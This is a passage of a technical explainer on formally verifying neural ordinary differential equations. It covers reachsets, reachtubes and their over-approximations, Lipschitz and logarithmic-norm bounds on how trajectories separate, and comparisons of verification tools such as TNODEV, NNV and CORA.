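# Reachset and reachtube over-approximation for verifying neural ODEs

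## Neural ODEs and what it means to verify one

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a machine-learning model in which a neural network determines how fast and in which direction a state changes. The state starts at the model's input, moves continuously for a set time, and ends at the model's output. Verifying such a model means proving that every input in a stated range, including untested ones, leads to acceptable behaviour. Reachability analysis does this by computing a region that contains every state the model can reach from those inputs and checking that it contains no forbidden state.

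### From differential equations to neural ODEs

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate of change of a quantity in terms of its present value. In ẋ = −x, the dot stands for the derivative with respect to time, so x shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. Many functions satisfy this equation, but adding a starting value, such as x(0) = 3, gives an initial value problem with the single solution x(t) = 3e^(−t). A solution followed through time is called a trajectory.

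The state x often has several components, such as the position and speed of a car. With n components, x is a point in n-dimensional space, and the equation ẋ = f(x) assigns a velocity to every point of that space. The function f is the vector field, and a trajectory is the path of a point that always moves with the velocity f assigns to its current location.

In a neural ODE, f is a trained neural network. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model under that name, starting from residual networks. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input x, giving x + f(x). Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving an ODE, does the same except that it multiplies f(x) by a short time step before adding it. With more layers and smaller steps, the sequence of corrections approaches a continuous motion, and a length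 of time replaces the number of layers. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the ODE version misread 0.42% of the images with 0.22 million parameters, while a residual network misread 0.41% with 0.60 million. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (Massaroli, 2020) traces continuous models of this kind to recurrent networks of 1983.

A two-dimensional example with two hidden neurons shows how the pieces fit:

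ẋ₁ = −tanh(x₁) − 2 tanh(x₂)

ẋ₂ = 2 tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The hidden layer applies it to each coordinate, and the output layer combines the two results with the weights −1, −2, 2 and −1. At the point (1, 0), where tanh(1) is about 0.76, the velocity is (−0.76, 1.52), so the state moves left and up. One Euler step of length 0.1 brings it to about (0.92, 0.15). Further steps trace an anticlockwise spiral towards the origin.

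Larger networks of this type have the form ẋ = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constant offsets, called biases. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with five hidden neurons term by term, and the spiral often used as a benchmark has ten. Chen and colleagues also let f depend directly on time, but this requires no separate treatment, because time can be added as a coordinate whose velocity is always 1.

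### The flow map, the Jacobian and sets of states

Verification depends more on how a whole set of starting states moves than on any single trajectory. The flow map χ_t describes this movement by sending each starting state x to the state χ_t(x) that its trajectory reaches after time t. For ẋ = −x, the flow map is χ_t(x) = e^(−t)x. Most nonlinear networks have no such formula, and a numerical solver approximates χ_t(x) for one starting state at a time.

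The Jacobian of a function is its table of partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the spiral above, the Jacobian of f at the origin has rows (−1, −2) and (2, −1). At (1, 0), where the tanh curve is flatter in the first coordinate, the rows are (−0.42, −2) and (0.84, −1). The flow map also has a Jacobian, called the deformation gradient, which measures how much neighbouring starting states spread apart or draw together by time t. For ẋ = −x it is the number e^(−t), so neighbours always draw together.

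A norm ‖x‖ measures the length of a vector, so ‖x − c‖ is the distance between the states x and c. The ball of radius δ around a centre c consists of all states x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ δ. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and its balls are discs in two dimensions and solid spheres in three. The maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, and its balls are squares and cubes. A box is slightly more general because each coordinate can have its own interval, as in [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.5, 0.5]. Some methods weight directions differently by using √(xᵀMx) as the length, where M is a positive definite matrix (a symmetric matrix for which xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x). A ball in such a norm is an ellipsoid, which can fit a set that the flow has stretched in one direction and squeezed in another.

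### The verification question

A verification problem for a neural ODE has three ingredients besides the network: an initial set X₀ of starting states, a set U of unsafe states, and a time horizon T. The question is whether every trajectory that starts in X₀ stays out of U up to time T. In symbols, the claim to prove is

χ_t(x) ∉ U for every x in X₀ and every t in [0, T].

It is enough to show that the set of all states reachable from X₀ does not intersect U. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a backward alternative, which is to compute the states from which a trajectory can enter U and check that the current state is not among them. Neural ODE verifiers mostly work forwards.

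What counts as unsafe depends on the use, and control is the most direct case. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) collects benchmarks that include an adaptive cruise controller, where a neural ODE models the motion of two cars and a separate network drives the rear one. The front car suddenly brakes at 2 m/s². Throughout the next five seconds, the rear car must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus the distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 m/s. U is the set of states in which the gap is smaller than this. In another benchmark, the neural ODE is part of the controller, which has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Four coordinates describe the cart and the pole, and eight describe the controller's internal state, so the trajectories run through a 12-dimensional space.

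Chen and colleagues proposed neural ODEs for time series recorded at irregular moments, such as medical tests and network traffic, because a continuous trajectory has a value at every moment. Scientific modelling is a newer use. *Continuous-Time Modelling of Black Hole Binary Evolution with Neural ODEs* (2026) applies them to pairs of black holes.

In a classifier, by contrast, time is only a substitute for depth. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that such a model uses nothing but the state at the final time, so the states along the way are irrelevant and the condition has to hold only at t = T. A typical question concerns robustness. Take an image of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels, and let every pixel vary by a small amount ε. The possible images form a box in 784 dimensions, and the classifier is robust at that image if it gives the same label to every image in the box. (In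 practice ordinary layers usually come before and after the ODE, an arrangement known as a general neural ODE.)

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness results for a class of five-dimensional neural ODEs with piecewise-linear vector fields and discrete time steps. Deciding whether a trajectory can enter a target region within T steps is NP-complete in the number of steps, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide every case. These results apply to the discretised model, not the exact flow, but they are a good reason to verify over a fixed horizon T and to expect the difficulty to grow with T.

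### Why simulation is not enough

The obvious way to check a model is to pick starting states in X₀, compute their trajectories and see whether any enters U. If one does, it is a counterexample and the property is false. If none does, the result covers only those starting states, unless further information extends it to others.

A small network shows how much this can leave out. Let ẋ₁ = tanh(x₁) and ẋ₂ = 1, where (x₁, x₂) is the position of a vehicle seen from above. The vehicle moves up the page at constant speed and drifts away from the line x₁ = 0 on whichever side it started. The initial set is the segment −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 at x₂ = 0. An obstacle occupies the region −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6, and the horizon is T = 6.

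Suppose we simulate 100 trajectories from evenly spaced starting points that include both ends of the segment. The two closest to the middle start at about ±0.0101. The system's exact solution is sinh(x₁(t)) = e^t sinh(x₁(0)), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which puts these two trajectories at about x₁ = ±1.19 when they pass height 5, clear of the obstacle. The other 98 pass further out, so all 100 runs are safe. Yet every trajectory that starts within 0.0079 of the middle hits the obstacle.

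Random starting points do little better. The dangerous band makes up about 0.8% of the initial set, so 100 random trials have about a 45% chance of missing it. More trials would help with this obstacle, but not with one further away. With the obstacle at height 10, the band shrinks to within about 0.00005 of the middle, and 10,000 evenly spaced starting points also miss it. Testing the exact midpoint would find the band here, but a different bias in the hidden neuron would shift the dividing line to a place that nobody has a reason to try.

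The deformation gradient explains this failure. At the dividing line, the flow up to time 5 multiplies small differences in x₁ by e⁵, or about 148, so nearby starting points end up far apart. A simulated trajectory is evidence about its neighbours only if there is also a bound on how far they can separate from it. Without such a bound, a finer grid only shrinks the unexamined gaps, and fine grids soon require too many simulations to run. Even ten values per coordinate in the 12-dimensional cart-and-pole problem require a trillion trajectories.

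Verification works with sets of states, so it also covers trajectories that nobody has simulated. If a computed region provably contains χ_t(x) for every x in X₀ and every t up to T, and that region does not touch U, then no trajectory starting in X₀ can enter U by time T. The region is usually larger than the true set of reachable states, so it may touch U even when no trajectory does. If it touches U, the result is therefore inconclusive.

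Testing can therefore show that a property fails, while verification can prove that it holds, and practical tools combine the two. The NNV verifier, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), looks for counterexamples first and uses reachability analysis only if it finds none. TNODEV, the verifier of Sayed and colleagues, does the same for neural ODEs, simulating from the corners, the centre and some random points of the initial set before it computes any enclosure.

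### A short history

Reachability tools for general ODEs came first, and there are now enough of them for an annual competition (*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, 2026). Tools such as CAPD, Flow* and CORA accept any suitable vector field, including in principle a neural network, but they can struggle with one in practice. *Lagrangian Reachtubes* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka et al., 2020) improved a general method from *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam et al., 2017) and tested it on a cart and pole with a neural ODE as controller. The resulting tool bounded the trajectories up to time 1, while Flow* and CAPD could not get beyond 0.135. The first method aimed specifically at neural ODEs, though it also works for other nonlinear ODEs, appeared the same year in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani et al., 2020), which proposed enclosures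 that hold with a stated probability. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner et al., 2022) extended that approach to longer time horizons. Also in 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built the first tool for general neural ODEs whose enclosures are certain. Their work became part of NNV, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes its latest version. All these tools for neural ODEs computed only one enclosure per question. In June 2026, TNODEV became the first tool for neural ODEs to carry out the whole sequence of searching for a counterexample, computing an enclosure and, if the result is inconclusive, splitting the initial set into smaller pieces and trying again.

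## Reachsets, reachtubes and over-approximations

Papers on neural ODEs often use the same words for the set of states a model can reach and for the larger set a tool computes instead. They also differ on which times a "reachtube" covers. These differences affect what a safety proof establishes.

### The exact sets and their enclosures

The reachset at time t is the set of all states that trajectories from the initial set X₀ occupy at that moment:

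R_t = { χ_t(x) : x in X₀ }

The reachtube over [0, T] is the union of the reachsets at all moments up to the horizon:

R_[0,T] = ⋃ R_t, taken over every t in [0, T]

For ẋ = −x with X₀ = [2, 3], the flow map multiplies every starting state by e^(−t). The reachset at time 1 is about [0.74, 1.10], and the reachtube over [0, 1] is about [0.74, 3].

The union does not include the time at which a trajectory reaches each state. For example, the state 2.5 belongs to this reachtube, although no trajectory is there at time 1. This does not matter if the unsafe set is fixed. If the unsafe set changes over time, as with a moving obstacle, the tube has to consist of pairs (t, x), with time as an added coordinate.

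An over-approximation, or enclosure, is any set that contains the exact reachset or reachtube. The interval [0.7, 1.2] encloses the reachset at time 1, and [0.7, 3.1] encloses the reachtube. A method is sound, or conservative, if the sets it computes never leave out a reachable state. Soundness alone is easy, since the whole state space is always a sound enclosure, but it is difficult to compute an enclosure that is also tight, meaning only slightly larger than the exact set.

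### One word for several sets

Sayed and colleagues define these terms the same way in the TNODEV paper. Their reachable set contains the exact states at the final time, their reachable tube is the union of reachable sets over all times, and they use a separate symbol for enclosures. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) instead defines an over-approximation as a family of sets, one for each time t ≥ 0, which keeps the timing information. It also allows outside inputs such as disturbances, and the reachset must then include the outcome of every permitted input.

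In the paper that introduced stochastic guarantees, Gruenbacher and colleagues first describe a reachset as the set of states reached at a given time, but from their formal definition onward, "reachset" means an enclosure of that set. A reachtube is then a sequence of these enclosures at chosen times t₁, …, t_k. The GoTube paper, also by Gruenbacher and colleagues, keeps this structure but calls the enclosures bounding balls and the sequence a bounding tube.

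*Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses a third definition. Its reachtube is also a sequence of computed sets with time stamps, but each set must contain every state reached between the previous stamp and its own. The paper's "reach set" covers a whole time interval, so most other authors would call it an exact reachtube.

The terms are clearer if "reachset" and "reachtube" refer only to the exact sets and anything computed is called an enclosure. A sequence of reachset enclosures at chosen times is then a time-stamped tube. It is guaranteed to contain the reachable states only at those times, whereas an enclosure of the reachtube also contains the states reached in between.

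### What happens between the time stamps

A rotation shows how much those moments can matter. Let ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁, a vector field that a network without activation functions can represent exactly. Every state circles the origin anticlockwise at a constant distance and returns to its starting point after 2π (about 6.28) units of time. The initial set is the disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), and the unsafe set is the disc of radius 0.1 around (−1, 0).

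Suppose a tool computes the exact reachset at times 2π, 4π, 6π and so on. Each of these reachsets equals the initial disc, so none touches the unsafe set. But at time π the reachset coincides with the unsafe disc, so every trajectory is unsafe, and it would be false to conclude from the computed reachsets that the system is safe up to time 6π.

Checking more time stamps reduces the problem but does not remove it. The exact reachtube is the ring of states between 0.9 and 1.1 from the origin. Each reachset is a disc that touches the ring's outer edge at only one point, so any finite number of discs leaves parts of the ring uncovered, and a small enough unsafe region could lie there undetected.

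Cyranka and colleagues developed their 2018 method for this reason. They describe the team's earlier algorithm, which bounded the states only at separate times, as "not sound in the continuous setting". They also wanted to handle hybrid systems, which switch from one differential equation to another. A switch can happen between two of these times and change the motion completely.

### Covering the gap

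A state that moves with speed at most s travels no further than sh during a step of length h. If the reachset at one time stamp lies in a ball of radius δ, then enlarging the radius to δ + sh covers all states up to the next time stamp. Finding s is difficult because it must bound the speed everywhere the trajectories go during the step, and the enclosure is supposed to establish where they go.

A bound on the reachset that uses only the maximum speed over the starting ball can be too small, because states may speed up after leaving the ball. Take ẋ = x with starting states in [0.9, 1.1] and a step of 0.5. The maximum speed in this interval is 1.1, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, but the furthest state reaches 1.81.

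Cyranka and colleagues avoid the error by bounding the speed over the enlarged ball itself. With B(c, Δ) for the ball of radius Δ around the centre c, they look for a Δ that satisfies

δ + h · max ‖f(x)‖ ≤ Δ, with the maximum taken over all x in B(c, Δ).

If such a Δ exists, every trajectory that starts within δ of c stays in B(c, Δ) for the whole step. To get out, it would have to travel more than Δ − δ. As long as it is inside, its speed is at most the maximum in the condition, so covering that distance takes longer than h. (A set that provably contains the trajectories throughout a step, before any finer calculation, is known as an a priori enclosure.)

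For the example ẋ = x, the condition gives Δ = 1.2 and the interval [−0.2, 2.2], which is loose but correct. For the rotation, the maximum speed over the enlarged disc is 1 + Δ, so the smallest radius is Δ = (0.1 + h)/(1 − h). With a step of 0.1, the radius is 0.22 and the 63 discs needed for a full turn stay more than 0.7 from the origin. This proves that the trajectories avoid an unsafe disc of radius 0.7 centred at the origin. With a step of 0.5, the radius is 1.2, every disc contains the origin, and the proof fails. With a step of 1 or more, no radius satisfies the condition, so the method cannot be used with time stamps that are 2π apart.

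An ordinary optimiser can underestimate the maximum speed over a ball, so Cyranka and colleagues use one only for a first guess. A solver called dReal then searches the ball for a state whose speed would violate the condition. If dReal proves that no such state exists, the algorithm keeps the radius. Otherwise, it enlarges the ball and tries again.

The argument uses only the distance travelled, so it also works backwards in time when f does not depend on time. One enlarged ball then covers one step before and one step after its time stamp, so the time stamps can be twice as far apart.

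For many neural ODEs, the weights give a bound on speed that holds over the whole state space. In the two-neuron spiral, for example, tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the speed is at most √10, or about 3.16, and a step of 0.01 needs an extra margin of at most 0.032. The bound is loose near the origin, where the states move slowly, but computing it doesn't require knowing where the trajectories go.

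Very short steps make the margin small. In the cart-and-pole test of LRT-NG, the tool from *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, Gruenbacher and colleagues used a step of 10⁻⁵ and an initial radius of 10⁻⁴. At a speed of 1, the missing margin would be a tenth of the initial radius, but a guarantee for all times still requires it.

For a classifier, only the final state matters, so an enclosure of the reachset at time T is enough. In TNODEV, Sayed and colleagues define every safety specification as a condition on the final state, so a "safe" verdict does not rule out an unsafe state earlier in the trajectory. Their method still needs to enclose the whole reachtube as an intermediate step, because it must bound the Jacobian of f wherever the trajectories may pass.

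### What an enclosure proves

If an enclosure of the reachtube does not intersect the unsafe set U, the system is safe up to time T. An intersection is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist only of states that the system cannot reach by then.

The interval [0.7, 1.2] encloses the reachset of ẋ = −x at time 1, whose exact upper end is about 1.10. If the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 1.3, the enclosure contains none of them, which proves that the model is safe at time 1. If the unsafe states begin at 1.15, the enclosure overlaps them, although no trajectory reaches them. If they begin at 1.05, the enclosure also overlaps them, but the trajectories that start above 2.86 are unsafe. We can't distinguish the last two cases from the enclosure alone.

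Gruenbacher and colleagues call an overlap between an enclosure and the unsafe set U a false positive if it contains no reachable states, and they regard avoiding such overlaps as the purpose of tight enclosures. An enclosure of the reachset at some time proves a violation only if it lies entirely inside U, because every trajectory is then unsafe at that time. Simulating any one trajectory would also reveal the violation, with much less computation.

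The test works the same way when U has several parts. A digit classifier has one unsafe region for each of the nine wrong digits, containing the outputs where that digit's score is at least as high as the correct digit's. The enclosure must not intersect any of these regions.

An under-approximation, or inner approximation, is a set that contains only reachable states, though not necessarily all of them. If it intersects U, some trajectory is unsafe. If it does not, the reachable states it leaves out may still be unsafe. For example, the end points of a hundred simulated trajectories, if computed exactly, form an under-approximation.

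Inner and outer approximations are useful together because the exact set lies between them, so the gap limits the error of both. Polyhedra (flat-sided shapes) can approximate a reachset from inside and outside to any desired precision if it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Early results guaranteed convexity for small enough initial balls or short enough times, but the permitted sizes could be too small to be useful in practice. *Convexity of reachable sets of nonlinear ordinary differential equations* (2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for convexity, and shows by example that this condition can allow balls large enough for real computations.

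Over-approximations can also help find counterexamples. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) presents a method that preserves the relation between starting states and reachable states during the computation. The method can then extract the part of a computed set that corresponds to a subset of the starting states almost instantly, which speeds up the search for an unsafe trajectory.

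### Why the exact set is out of reach

For a linear vector field ẋ = Ax + b, the reachset of a box of starting states can be computed exactly, apart from rounding. The flow map is χ_t(x) = Mx + c, where M is the matrix exponential e^(At), so the reachset is a slanted box. Most nonlinear networks have no such formula. Their reachset is a curved region, and no finite list of solutions determines its outline.

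The missing formula does not by itself make exact prediction undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case, because an algorithm can approximate a solution as closely as desired without a formula. Gruenbacher and colleagues infer undecidability from the missing formula in the GoTube paper, but the actual proofs use differential equations that simulate a computer. In the construction described in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, from 2009, a point in space encodes the complete state of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the solution at time T encodes the machine's state after T steps. If the target region encodes the states in which the machine has halted, the trajectory enters it exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether that happens. According to *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid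 Systems*, reachability is undecidable even for some hybrid systems whose trajectories are straight lines between switches.

These results concern unlimited time. Over a fixed horizon and with a well-behaved vector field, more computation can in principle bring an enclosure as close to the reachset as desired. Even then, approximation cannot determine whether the reachset intersects U if the two touch at a single point, because any remaining error is consistent with either answer. In practice, limited computing resources stop the refinement much earlier.

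### Measuring tightness

Because the exact set is unknown, papers cannot compare an enclosure with it and instead compare tools with each other, most often by volume. Cyranka and colleagues report both the total and the average volume of a tube's segments. In a ten-second test with a simple car model, their method had a total of 0.24, while CAPD had 2.8. Totals depend on the number of segments, because neighbouring segments overlap and the overlap counts each time. Averages are less sensitive to this.

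Volumes are hard to interpret in high dimensions. On a 17-dimensional model of a quadcopter, Gruenbacher and colleagues found an average volume of 9.3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ for LRT-NG and 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ for CAPD. CAPD's volume is about 10²⁴ times LRT-NG's, but the 17th root of this ratio is only about 27, so CAPD's enclosure was about 27 times as wide in a typical direction. An enclosure can also have a tiny volume and still be much wider than the initial set. LRT-NG's average volume for the cart and pole with a neural ODE controller was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ in 12 dimensions. A cube of that volume has sides of about 0.006, whereas the initial set was only 0.0002 across.

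Sayed and colleagues include this conversion in their measure, the geometric mean width. It is the nth root of the volume, where n is the number of dimensions, and it equals the side length of a cube with the same volume. For a box, it is the geometric mean of the side lengths.

Neither measure shows how far an enclosure extends in a particular direction. An ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.001 has the same area as a disc of radius 0.1, but it can touch an unsafe set a hundred times further away. *RAZeR* (2026), which presents a method for simplifying enclosures, instead adds up the half-widths of the surrounding box. A single long side then makes the sum large, though the sum also depends on the units of each coordinate. Verification depends on how far the enclosure extends towards U, so a tool that does worse on every general measure can still prove the property.

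### What the shape of an enclosure costs

Tools store enclosures as simple shapes, and a shape that does not fit the reachset adds states that no trajectory reaches. For example, if a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. The extra area comes entirely from the choice of boxes, since the rotation is calculated exactly. A method that puts a new box around the set at every step adds unreachable states repeatedly, which is known as the wrapping effect.

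Balls also become loose over-approximations when the flow stretches a set. If the flow stretches a disc tenfold in one direction and squeezes it tenfold in the other, the resulting ellipse has the original area, but the smallest disc around it has 100 times that area. LRT-NG therefore uses ellipsoids. Because it rounds up in its calculations, the ellipsoid can still extend beyond the ball it computes for the same time. Both contain the reachset, so their intersection does too, and LRT-NG uses this intersection to tighten its next step.

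More flexible shapes fit better and take longer to compute. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, which in two dimensions gives parallelograms, hexagons and other symmetric polygons. A star set is a flat-sided region that linear inequalities describe, and it need not be symmetric. Sayed and colleagues compared TNODEV's boxes with both on the ten-neuron spiral and on a five-dimensional network whose states can settle at a fixed point:

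| Tool | Shape | Spiral: mean width | Spiral: time | Fixed point: mean width | Fixed point: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | box | 2.031 | 0.30 s | 0.030 | 0.32 s |
| NNV 2.0 | star set | 0.507 | 4.20 s | 0.040 | 2.16 s |
| CORA | zonotope | 0.467 | 24.99 s | 0.022 | 12.34 s |

The spiral rotates the initial box, and TNODEV's enclosure has about 19 times the area of CORA's. On the other network the reachset is closer to an upright box, and the difference is small. The figures for star sets are too high because Sayed and colleagues measured the smallest box around each set. They did this because exact volumes of such shapes take a great deal of computation in high dimensions. The apparent advantage of boxes over star sets on the second network may therefore come from the measurement.

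Flexible shapes also become more complicated as the computation proceeds. A zonotope gains line segments with each step, so a tool has to periodically replace it with a simpler one that contains it. *RAZeR* tests ways of doing this on eleven nonlinear problems. Its own method gave tighter results than the established methods on almost all of them, and some runs with those methods failed because the set grew far too large.

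Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, recommend boxes for high-dimensional and real-time applications because they are fast. Their later tests with image classifiers qualify this advice. One classifier contains a linear neural ODE with a 676-dimensional state. Star sets passed through it without loss, while boxes became about seven times as wide. When every pixel could vary by half a grey level, TNODEV proved 29 of 50 images robust in about 2 seconds each, and NNV 2.0 proved 49 in about 11 seconds each. When the variation was one grey level, TNODEV proved only one image robust, and NNV 2.0 still proved 49.

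## Lipschitz continuity

Lipschitz continuity of the vector field limits how fast neighbouring trajectories can move apart, which makes it possible to compute enclosures. It also guarantees that only one trajectory leaves each starting state, which is necessary for the flow map to be well defined.

### Global and local versions

A function f is globally Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

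‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Every such L is a Lipschitz constant of f, though "the" Lipschitz constant usually means the smallest. In one dimension, a Lipschitz constant limits how steep the graph can be. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, at the origin, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In higher dimensions, the Jacobian replaces the slope, and the smallest L is the largest norm of the Jacobian at any point. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, which is called the spectral norm when lengths are Euclidean.

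A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood on which the function is Lipschitz, even if no single constant L holds everywhere. For example, x² has slope 2x, so L = 20 is enough between −10 and 10, but no constant is large enough for the whole real line. Every function with continuous derivatives is locally Lipschitz. The function √|x| is continuous but not locally Lipschitz at 0, because its average slope between 0 and a positive x is 1/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

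### One trajectory from each starting state

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem states that if f is locally Lipschitz, the problem ẋ = f(x), x(0) = x₀ has exactly one solution over some interval of time. If f is globally Lipschitz, this solution exists for all time. (With a merely local constant, it may escape to infinity after a finite time.)

The proof rewrites the problem as x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds and repeatedly substitutes a guess for x into the right-hand side to get the next guess. For ẋ = −x with x(0) = 3, the constant guess 3 gives 3 − 3t, the next round gives 3 − 3t + 1.5t², and further rounds add more terms of the series for 3e^(−t). If two guesses differ by at most D over an interval of length h, they differ by at most LhD after one round. When h is less than 1/L, each round brings them closer, so all guesses converge to the same solution.

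Continuity of f is enough for a solution to exist, at least for a short time. Lipschitz continuity also makes the solution unique and, if it holds globally, guarantees existence for all time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give existence as their reason for assuming Lipschitz continuity, but short-time existence doesn't require it.

Without Lipschitz continuity, an ODE can have more than one solution from the same initial state. For example, ẋ = 2√|x| with x(0) = 0 has the solution x(t) = 0, since the velocity at 0 is 0, and also the solution x(t) = t², since its derivative 2t equals 2√(t²) for t ≥ 0. The state can also stay at 0 until any time c ≥ 0 and then follow (t − c)². At time 1, the solutions with c between 0 and 1 have reached (1 − c)², so the reachset is the whole interval [0, 1], although the initial set is a single point.

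A solver finds only one of these solutions. Euler's method computes a velocity of 0 at the start, so it returns 0 at every step, whatever the step size. If the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 0.5, the simulation does not show that they can be reached. Starting at 10⁻¹² instead of 0 would put the exact solution at about 1.000002 at time 1, so an error the size of a rounding error can change the answer from 0 to about 1. Networks with the usual activation functions avoid this problem because none of those functions has an infinite slope.

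### How fast trajectories can separate

Let d(t) be the distance between two trajectories x(t) and y(t). Their velocities differ by ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, which is at most L times their distance, so

d′(t) ≤ L d(t).

It follows that e^(−Lt) d(t) never increases, because its derivative is e^(−Lt) (d′(t) − L d(t)), which is zero or negative. It therefore stays at or below its starting value d(0), which gives the Grönwall bound:

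‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(Lt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

This bound turns one trajectory into an enclosure. If the initial set is a ball of radius δ around c, every state at time t lies within e^(Lt)δ of χ_t(c). The exponential factor can make the enclosure very large. With L = 5 and T = 2, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so an initial radius of 0.01 grows to about 220.

No better bound is possible from L alone. In the vehicle example ẋ₁ = tanh(x₁), L is 1 and small differences at the dividing line grow by a factor of e^t. But L is also 1 for ẋ = −x, where all trajectories draw together. At time 2, the bound allows the distance between two trajectories to be 7.4 times its initial value, but the true factor is 0.14. For ẋ = −5x at the same time, the bound is a factor of 22,000 and the true factor is 0.00005. The constant L limits how much two velocities differ, but does not determine whether the difference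 moves the states apart or together.

A local constant gives the same bound if both trajectories stay in a convex region where the constant applies. Matzakos (2026) states the bound in this form in *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs*. An a priori enclosure can supply the region.

### The logarithmic norm

A sharper rate comes from the part of the velocity difference that points along x − y, since only this part changes the distance. Suppose that

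⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ m ‖x − y‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). This is a one-sided Lipschitz condition. The squared distance changes at the rate 2⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩, so d′(t) ≤ m d(t), and the distance grows by a factor of at most e^(mt). Unlike L, the number m can be negative, in which case the trajectories converge.

For a differentiable f, a suitable m is the largest logarithmic norm of its Jacobian J over the region. The logarithmic norm of a matrix is

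μ(J) = lim (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0 from above,

where I is the identity matrix. An Euler step of length h multiplies a small difference between states by approximately I + hJ, so μ(J) is the fastest rate at which such a difference can begin to grow. In the Euclidean norm it equals the largest eigenvalue of ½(J + Jᵀ). *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* calls it the matrix measure and uses it for reachability whether the trajectories converge or not.

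For ẋ = −x, the logarithmic norm is −1 and the bound e^(−t) is exact. For the rotation ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁, the logarithmic norm is 0, so distances never grow, but the Grönwall bound with L = 1 multiplies the radius by about 535 every full turn.

The two-neuron spiral is less simple because its Jacobian varies with the state. The logarithmic norm is −1 at the origin and about −0.06 at (1, 0), and it approaches 0.62 where one tanh is steep and the other almost flat. Over the whole plane, the distance between two trajectories can therefore grow by a factor of at most 3.4 in two units of time, whereas the Lipschitz constant √5 gives a bound of 87. Within 0.5 of the origin, the logarithmic norm is at most −0.65. Trajectories that start there stay there, because the origin is an equilibrium and they only get closer to it.

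The logarithmic norm depends on how we measure length, and a well-chosen weighting of the coordinates can give a much tighter bound over long times but a looser one over short times. Let ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂. All trajectories eventually converge, but the Euclidean logarithmic norm is 4 because x₂ can at first push x₁ away from zero. If we measure length as √(x₁² + (100x₂)²) instead, the logarithmic norm is −0.95. Converting back to Euclidean distance can introduce a factor of up to 100, so the distance between trajectories grows by at most a factor of 100e^(−0.95t). This bound is tighter than the Euclidean bound e^(4t) from about t = 0.93 onward.

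*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic norm to bound how fast solutions diverge in neural ODEs of the form ẋ = σ(Ax + b), where the slope of the activation function σ always lies between a small positive number and 1. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of these slopes. The largest logarithmic norm of DA over all permitted D is a rate δ⋆ that holds in the whole state space, so the difference between two solutions grows by at most a factor of e^(δ⋆T) over time T. Because the maximum may come from a combination of slopes that no state produces, δ⋆ can overestimate the true rate but cannot underestimate it.

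*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of about 4.65 for a trained digit classifier with T = 1. The flow map therefore stretches differences by a factor of at most 104.6, and the constant of the whole classifier is at most this number times the norms of the linear layers around the ODE. This classifier was fragile, though a large upper bound alone does not prove fragility. Small changes to the images, designed to mislead it, reduced its accuracy from 97.7% to 49.5% at a strength of 0.06 and to 6.2% at 0.12. Training for a smaller constant would make enclosures tighter but would limit which functions the model can approximate. For example, a model whose constant is at most 5 cannot closely imitate the function 10x.

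### From the vector field to the flow map

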